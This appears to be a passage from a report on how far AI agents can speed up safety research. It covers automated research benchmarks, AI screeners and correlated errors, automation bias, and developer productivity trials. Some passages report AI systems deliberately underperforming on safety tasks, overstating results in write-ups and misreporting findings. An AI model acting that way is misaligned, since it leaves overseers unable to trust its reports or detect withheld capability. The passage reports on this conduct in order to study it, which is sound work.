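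They also showed that a method agents develop on a single benchmark may not work on others. One team of agents closed 70.9% of the gap on the one prompt-injection benchmark it had to work on. On two benchmarks the team had never seen, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, and the negative result means it made the model worse. A researcher who saw only the 70.9% would have thought the method worked.

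People also have to understand the winning methods. Each agent wrote its short paper before training and couldn't change it afterwards, so it couldn't invent a justification to fit the result. A monitor rejected any paper that didn't match its code. At ten minutes each, reading all 1,601 papers would take about 267 hours, but reading the ten winners would take less than two. The score saves this time only if people can trust it enough to skip the rest.

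This helps to explain why Wen and colleagues found their agents' solutions much quicker to verify than to propose. They don't say how many hours either would take. Their comparison leaves out the work of building the tests, which they call substantial. For the coding task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level so that agents couldn't guess the answer from the difficulty. They also expect the agents' ideas to become harder to verify if only the score guides the search.

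### When there is no score to climb

Many research questions don't come with a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for the conference.

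One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, a topic close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model was trained on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and GPUs for experiments.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

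The agents' starting ideas were also reasonable and resembled those the original authors had first tried. But the agents gave up on them after small, inconclusive tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within fourteen hours, and then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. David Africa, the alignment researcher from the second section and one of the graders, noticed that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, it turned to more limited and duller ones.

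AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the agents' drafts and raised many of the same problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the lead agents had faked or hidden results. In five cases a subordinate agent misreported something, and the lead agent caught it each time. Checking the papers still took a lot of work, because the faults were in the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them. Kirgis and colleagues say reviews this thorough take experts days, which is one reason the study covered only two questions.

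Suppose that answering one of these questions takes 40 working days by hand, briefing the agent takes one, and reviewing its paper takes three. By the formula in the second section, the agent would break even if it succeeded 10% of the time. Two failures can't show that the true rate is below 10%, because even an agent with a 78% success rate would fail twice in a row about one time in twenty.

The agents had time, money and accurate criticism, but they still didn't change their approach. Kirgis and colleagues saw many of the same faults when they repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent also spent its whole budget in just over two days, most of it before it had chosen a solution to test properly.

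The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the graders found some of the work useful, including the literature reviews and a few minor findings. So a researcher who chose the hypotheses and experiments herself and left the engineering to an agent might save a lot of time, though Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this.

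A measurable goal doesn't guarantee success either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents had not seen this method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they knew about the human method from their training.

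The agents' write-ups also overstated their results. The article's subtitle sums up whether AI can automate this research: "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Here, a reader could compare the write-up with the measured gain. On a question like those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, she would have to examine the experiments themselves to find out whether the conclusions were justified. (A later section covers the argument that research of this kind needs a different approach.)

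Newer models do well on parts of a researcher's job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% of the available marks. That score is not the share of tasks that were ready to use. Work that earns two thirds of the marks might need a few minutes of repair or have to be redone from scratch, and whether the AI saved any time depends on which.

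### A proposed benchmark for safety research

No broad benchmark shows which safety tasks researchers can give to which model. AuditBench and SAEScientist-Bench, described in earlier sections, each cover one kind of work. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, November 2026) proposes a larger benchmark of tasks with numerical, easily checked results, such as finding hidden flaws in a model, making a model resist jailbreaks, and improving the training of small models. This benchmark doesn't exist yet.

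People would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving and why. According to the post, some questions may be hard to measure, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models. The benchmark could help researchers decide what to delegate by showing how often each model succeeds at each kind of task. They would also need to know how long the results take to check. The proposal doesn't include this measurement, but the benchmark's designers could time the people who review the answers.

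The benchmark might also help to detect models that deliberately do worse than they can. The post cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra did this on safety research tasks. An automated search depends on the agents trying their best, because the score of a working method doesn't reveal whether an agent has held back a better one. If the agents in the April study had stopped at 0.5, their score would still have been more than twice the human score, and Wen and colleagues would have had no obvious reason to suspect that 0.97 was possible.

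## Can a second AI take over the checking?

A second AI can cut the number of outputs people have to read, sometimes by more than two thirds, but it tends to miss many of the same errors as the first. It saves the most time on bulk work where a missed error does little harm. People still have to check the outputs it passes when an error could waste days.

### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose an AI writes 100 feature labels and 20 of them are wrong. A second AI, the screener, passes 10% of the wrong labels and 85% of the right ones. Seventy labels pass, and two of those are wrong, or about 3%. If the screener shares the first model's blind spots and passes half the wrong labels, 78 pass and ten of those are wrong, or about 13%. In general, if a share $q$ of the outputs is wrong, and the screener passes a share $m$ of the wrong ones and $r$ of the right ones, the error rate among the outputs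 that pass is

$$\frac{qm}{qm+(1-q)r}.$$

When most outputs are useless, a second AI can screen them so that people check only the ones it passes. Say 5% of an AI's proposed attacks on a model work, and each takes 15 minutes to check. Without a screener, a researcher spends five hours checking for each working attack found. The better screener cuts this to about 49 minutes, and the one that passes half the failures cuts it to three hours. Either screener rejects 15% of the working attacks, but a person still checks every attack the team uses.

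When most outputs are good, people can check only the ones the screener flags. With the better screener, a person reads 30 of the 100 labels. At two minutes per label, skipping the other 70 saves 140 minutes but leaves two wrong labels unread, so screening saves time overall if each of those wastes less than 70 minutes. The weaker screener leaves ten wrong labels unread, so it saves time only if each wastes less than about 16 minutes. Even the weaker screener may be acceptable for a rough index of features.

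The same calculation gives a different answer for the scripts in the second section, which each took 15 minutes to check and wasted 900 minutes if a bug got through. Reading only the flagged scripts saves time overall only if a missed bug wastes less than 525 minutes, or less than about 660 if the researcher would have missed a fifth of the bugs herself. Because 900 minutes is above both limits, she should keep checking every script.

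### How often models make the same mistake

If two models are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong on the same item is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both are wrong on 0.5% of items if their errors are independent, but on as many as 5% if the second model errs only where the first one does.

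In one test, 15 open-weight models judged true and false claims. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The test was hard because each claim was paired with its opposite, and half of the claims were false.

A common precaution is to use a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The classifiers' errors were about as correlated as the errors in the models' written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each checker's accuracy mattered at least as much as the correlation, so a team should usually choose a more accurate checker over one that differs more from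 the model being checked.

Suppose the first model is wrong on 20% of items, and the screener would be wrong on 10% of the same items. Suppose also that the screener passes every mistake it would have made itself. If the two models' errors are independent, the screener misses 10% of the first model's errors. It misses about 26% if the correlation between their errors is 0.26, and about 32% if it is 0.36.

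Adding more judges and taking a vote helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.2, and at that correlation no number of judges could exceed 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% if the judges had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

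The "right" answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed on. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings. But Kohli estimates that difficulty explains at most about a third of the shortfall.

A vote discards an objection that only one model raises, so pooling every objection and having a person sort through them may be better for finding errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Pooling objections also adds false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure, and the time spent reading them could cancel part of the gain.

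Pooling several models' answers helps because the models rarely all fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found that all 17 models in one comparison were wrong on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, while at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 graduate-level science questions. It is harder to tell which model is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote often discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but a person who can quickly check that model's objection can still use the answer.

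Whether a second AI catches an error also depends on the type of error. In a small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a faulty leap-year rule, in every run. Its detection rate for bugs that required knowledge of a particular field ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known points. In all five reviews, Claude missed this, questioned whether the data were sorted, and declared the function correct. An experiment that measures the wrong thing has the same kind of flaw.

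Telling an AI reviewer to refute a result may help. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory and OpenAI's Codex try to refute them. The pair caught three of its own false claims, including one that Koren thinks a single confident pass would have missed. The test covered one problem, and nobody has verified the claims that survived.

### Do shared errors grow as models improve?

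*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. Better models can still leave fewer errors after screening, even if the screener catches a smaller share of them. Suppose that, in the example above, the first model's error rate falls from 20% to 10% and the screener's from 10% to 5%, while the correlation between their errors doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. The share of items that both models get wrong falls from 5% to 3.8%, but the screener now misses 38% of the first model's errors instead of 25%.

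A judge may also favour its own model's work, which is a separate problem from making the same mistakes. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model in a medical test ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Both rankings were of the same answers, so answer quality alone can't explain the gap. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

This bias may also grow with capability, though the evidence is less consistent. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and the small Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38% to +90% on one benchmark. All these models are now old. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also warns that simple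 comparisons can fail to separate bias from a real difference in quality. A team should still avoid scoring labels with the model that wrote them, though switching to another model family does little about mistakes the models share.

### People working with an AI critic

The second AI can point out possible errors to the human checker instead of replacing her. OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People who saw a model's criticisms of an answer found more flaws, both minor and serious, than people without help. They took about as long, or slightly longer because they had more to write.

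Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than they did, but it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so their main contribution was removing its false alarms.

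McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". People who reviewed the answers it flagged, using its criticism, found a serious problem in 24% of them. Without the critic, a second person gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. A reviewer would therefore reread about four answers to find each serious problem instead of about 17. The two groups of answers differed because the critic had selected one of them, as a screener is meant to do.

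Help with finding errors does not necessarily save time. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code with or without an automated review to start from. Those given one accepted 89% of the issues it raised, but they saved no time because they had to check its comments.

CriticGPT saw only short, isolated pieces of code. OpenAI now gives its reviewer the whole code repository and lets it run the code, and reports that it catches more errors and raises fewer false alarms as a result. The reviewer examines every code change at the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. Like authors' approval of Google's paper assistant, these reactions don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. Another limitation is that the same model writes and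 reviews the code.

Researchers have also begun to test which cases people should review and what to show them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI and paid raters check 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy. The AI answered each question up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that matched. People took over the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

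| Who checked the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people taking the 280 uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The AI was right on 60.5% of the uncertain cases, while people were right on 71.3% without help. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences.

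The gain also took roughly 100 hours of work, because each uncertain sentence needed around five ratings and raters completed about 15 an hour. That is nearly an hour and a half for each of the 69 additional correct verdicts, which is worthwhile if a wrong verdict would waste a day, but not if it would waste ten minutes.

When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than raters without help, while those who saw only the sources did no worse. When the AI was right, raters who saw only the sources did better than those without help (79.3% against 71.3%). In a later round, after the raters had practised, the sources no longer helped, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence along with everything else lowered their accuracy.

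Jain and colleagues also showed raters two AI arguments for opposite answers, which didn't help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that a debate between AIs raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. If that result holds more widely, replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI would lose most of the benefit.

### When approval makes people careless

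Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to trust an automated system too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms, following wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system didn't flag. The developers in the code-review experiment above risked the second because they concentrated on the lines the AI had highlighted.

A mediocre AI screener can be worse than none if it makes the person checking after it less careful. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, and a person checking them on her own catches 80% of the errors, so four get through. If a screener first removes half the wrong outputs and she checks the rest just as carefully, two errors get through. If she relaxes because an AI has approved everything she sees, and catches only 40% of the remaining errors, six get through.

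In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how well 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company emissions reports. Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits, but only 31% of those that required applying the definitions they had been given. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants or starting with three wrong figures in a row made no real difference. People rejected fewer figures when they were asked to correct each one they rejected, though their overall accuracy hardly changed.

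Everyone in the study saw AI suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions worsened their performance. The participants were also online workers with no stake in the figures. A survey of earlier research, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. Safety researchers checking their own experiments may therefore be more careful than Beck and colleagues' participants, but nobody appears to have measured this.

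People who read the same AI review may also end up with similar opinions. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who worked from one AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is only one example, but a team that wants independent opinions should probably collect them before anyone reads the AI's review. Earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that people rely less on a wrong recommendation if they make their own decision before seeing it.

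AI reviewers can also check too little. In the second section's experiment, Lijo made an AI reviewer check far less by understating how often the drafts were wrong. Adding a warning to treat such claims as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI noted that the stated error rate was unverified and then checked nothing. It is safer to leave claims about the first AI's accuracy out of the reviewer's instructions.

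### How to test a checker

A team can estimate what share of errors its screener misses by planting some. The team takes 100 outputs that people have confirmed are right, puts one error into each of 50, shuffles all 100 and runs the screener on them. If the screener catches 45 of the 50 errors, its true detection rate for errors like these is probably between 78% and 97%.

The untouched outputs show how often the screener rejects good work. Without them, a screener that rejects everything would get a perfect score. Kirgis and colleagues could not rule out that the AI reviewers in their study would reject any paper, because both papers they examined deserved rejection. The reviewers raised the most serious flaws but listed them among many minor ones, so a test should also record how prominently a reviewer reports each error. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) recommends that if the reviewer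 also edits the work, the test should count the errors the reviewer fixes and the errors it introduces.

Planted errors can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues' contractors wrote bugs that the critic sometimes missed, so they were subtler than the bugs people had caught in ordinary work. In Lijo's test, figures copied from the wrong company left visible duplicates in the draft, and the reviewer caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% of other errors. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information from the paper. A good test therefore includes missing controls and caveats as well as wrong numbers.

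Running the same few cases repeatedly is a poor substitute for testing more cases. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested code reviewers on eight cases, three times each. One setup found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another found it in 14. The difference looks significant if all 24 runs are treated as independent ($p = 0.017$), but not after allowing for the repeats ($p = 0.0625$). Kwon estimates that it would take 12 to 25 cases to settle whether the two setups differ.

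Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that takes less work and doesn't require known correct answers. It gives the checker a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two checkers accept both claims, they share an error. But a checker that consistently gets the comparison backwards passes this test, so passing doesn't show that a checker is reliable.

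To estimate the error rate of a whole batch, a team can combine the screener's verdicts with a random sample that people have checked. Let $A$ be the share of the whole batch that the AI flags, $a$ the share it flags in the sample, and $h$ the share of the sample that people find wrong. The corrected estimate is

$$h+\lambda(A-a)$$

where $\lambda$ depends on how closely the AI's verdicts follow people's. For the better screener above it is about 0.57. Suppose that screener flags 30% of 16,384 labels. People check 100 of them and find 22 wrong, and the AI had flagged 34 of the same 100. The sample happened to contain more flagged labels than usual, so the corrected estimate is 0.22 + 0.57 × (0.30 − 0.34), or just under 20%.

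This makes 100 human checks about as informative as 175 would be without the AI. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that such corrections can't reduce the number of human checks by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it judges. The saving also depends on the screener catching the first model's errors. With the screener that passes half of them, 100 human checks are only about as informative as 113 without the AI.

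## How much time do researchers save in practice?

People tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had cut their working time by a fifth, but it had actually made them slower. Later trials suggest that AI now saves programmers some time, but much less than most figures AI companies report for their own staff.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do anyway, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro,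 a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%).

These times include prompting, checking and repair, but not time lost later to errors nobody caught. The developers knew their code very well, which probably made it harder for AI to help. AI could save more time for a researcher writing a new experiment with an unfamiliar library.

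### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
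| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

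Leaving out a few tasks where AI saves the most time can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI halves her total time, from 38 hours to about 19. If she submits only the first nine tasks, the trial will find a saving of 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. Other developers ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they had trouble saying how long each task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour AI, compared with about 6% in the uncorrected data.

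To avoid these problems, METR proposed giving everyone the same task instead of letting people choose. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud (November 30, 2026), describes a first attempt. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

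This task is much closer to safety research than maintaining an old software project is. But the trial compared two models, so it doesn't measure how much time either saves over working by hand. The task was also easy to check, since anyone can run the script and time it.

A better model may make less difference in ordinary work. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of its Claude Code users went back to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard used this as a natural experiment and found that the rate at which developers got code merged (accepted into a project) barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026). Starting to use a coding agent at all had a much larger effect than switching between models.

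Hua's result doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's comparison, so developers gave up less by going back to it. Merging also depends on how quickly other people review the code, and a better model may not speed up those reviews.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

Automated tests can make AI-written code look more useful than it is. METR (2026) examined AI solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source software. Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. After METR adjusted for this strictness, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge.

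Some of the rejected changes were badly written. Others broke another part of the software or didn't fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half of the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the automated tests, but that task length fell to about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions.

METR asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. These are the two main numbers in the break-even formula, but METR didn't publish them or estimate how many minutes the repairs would take. When half of the changes are usable and the rest can't be repaired quickly, AI saves time only if setup and review together take less than half as long as writing the change by hand.

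The maintainers rated how close each change was to being finished. Even when METR counted every change that was more than 80% finished as a success, the AI scores were about half those from the automated tests, so many of the rejected changes needed more than minor fixes. However, unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, and all the models are now old.

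Newer models' work still needs repair. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group whose earlier test appeared in the seventh section. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Some of the work also moves from the person who writes the code to the person who reviews it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than their output. A study that timed only the people writing the code would miss much of this increase.

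These findings matter for safety research because much of it consists of experimental code, such as scripts that plant a flaw in a model or record its internal activity. A researcher may use a script only once, so she can ignore many of the style problems that a maintainer would reject. But the maintainers had tests to remove the most obvious failures before they started reading, and she often has none. If a script accidentally measures a model on its own training data, it will run without an error and produce a believable number.

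### What Anthropic's figures mean

Estimates of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic in 2026 range from 1.7 to 12 times, partly because they refer to different things. In the table, "measured" means someone counted the output, "modelled" means someone calculated the figure from assumptions, and "felt" means staff gave their own estimates.

| Estimate | What increased | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Individual productivity with Claude Opus 4.6, median answer | Felt |
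| 4× | Individual productivity in April, average answer | Felt |
| 8× | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | Measured |
| More than 2× | Researchers' output, calculated from the merged code | Modelled |
| About 12× | Individual productivity with unreleased models | Felt |
| 1.7× | Anthropic's overall pace of AI progress, due to AI | Modelled |

The first estimate comes from a survey of 16 staff, reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's document on the model's abilities and risks. Their answers ranged from a 30% to a 700% gain. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey was weak evidence because of the small sample, coarse answer choices and framing of the questions.

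The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites the April survey, but its own forecast put the coding speed-up at only about twofold. It also cites a private estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of a 1.7-fold speed-up across all AI research labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also casts doubt on the fourfold figure. It suggests that better measurements inside Anthropic could settle the disagreement.

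Merged code can be counted directly, but eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate the gain in researchers' output that this implies, and got more than two times with every model. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. If AI writes three lines where a person would write one, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with the estimate.

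The 1.7 figure is based on a METR investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, to calculate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

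That estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when one includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

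Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower. In an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version of that document. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

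None of these estimates is specifically about safety researchers. The closest figures come from METR's technical staff, who study what AI models can do and what risks they pose. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of them. It used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, then compared this with the time its staff had actually spent. The estimated speed-up ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. This is a modelled estimate, since only the time with AI is based on real work.

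Epoch AI used a similar method on 7,524 merged changes to OpenAI's Codex software. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced more than an experienced developer could in 24 hours without AI. This is also a modelled estimate of output, and it doesn't show how long other people took to review the code.

### Why the estimates run high

People give AI the tasks that suit it best. METR's transcript analysis covered only tasks for which staff had chosen to use Claude Code, so even if the figure of 13 is accurate, it doesn't mean that anyone did 13 times as much work overall. If those tasks would have taken a tenth of a researcher's week by hand, doing them 13 times faster makes the whole week's work only 1.10 times faster. Choosing tasks this way makes transcript estimates look too high. In METR's second trial, the estimate was too low because participants held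 back the tasks best suited to AI.

AI also leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report a speed-up of 3.9 times. But if the website doesn't help her research, she has done only 36 hours of useful work, less than in an ordinary week.

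METR (2026) tried to separate these effects in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median estimates were that AI made tasks three times faster but made respondents' work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the 2025 trial, although METR also says their work may differ from other people's.

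All of these answers are subjective estimates, and few of the people METR emailed took part. Seven people estimated a gain of ten times or more in at least two answers. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Even a real speed-up on useful tasks may not speed up a project by much, because of Amdahl's law, which came up in the second section. If a share $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

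$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour project writing code, and AI makes the coding five times as fast. The coding then takes four hours instead of 20, but the other work still takes 20, so the project takes 24 hours and is 1.67 times as fast. If she also needs four extra hours to check the code, the project takes 28 hours and is 1.43 times as fast. Even if AI wrote perfect code instantly, the project would be at most twice as fast.

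An Anthropic study of more than 200,000 conversations gives a rough idea of how large $f$ might be in science generally. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), says that AI used to its full potential could take over 27% to 52% of researchers' hours on a new project, with a median of 38%. If those hours disappeared, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.1 times. These are modelled estimates of what AI could do, and any checking time they leave out would reduce the gain.

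For a whole laboratory, computing power can be the bottleneck. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour $L$ and the computing power for experiments $C$ are equally important:

$$\text{research progress} \propto \sqrt{L\,C}.$$

If researchers work twice as fast with the same computers, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, estimates that AI would need to make researchers at Anthropic four to nine times faster to double the company's rate of progress. She raises this to perhaps ten times today because the easiest improvements have already been made. Staff informally report a similar gain of twelve times, but the agreement is weak evidence because her estimate depends heavily on assumptions and theirs is based on their impressions.

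According to Redwood Research's article, Anthropic made a very different estimate, that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed, or about fortyfold if the observed gain was fourfold. The effect of faster researchers on overall progress is therefore at least as uncertain as how much faster they are.

### The trial that safety research needs

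None of these trials compared how long it takes to check an AI's feature labels, audits or proofs with how long it takes to do the same work by hand. No study in the earlier sections timed both either. Kim and colleagues' experts needed about a minute to check a label, for example, but nobody timed them writing one. Samuel Bowman's audit took two hours with AI-generated transcripts, and nobody attempted it without them.

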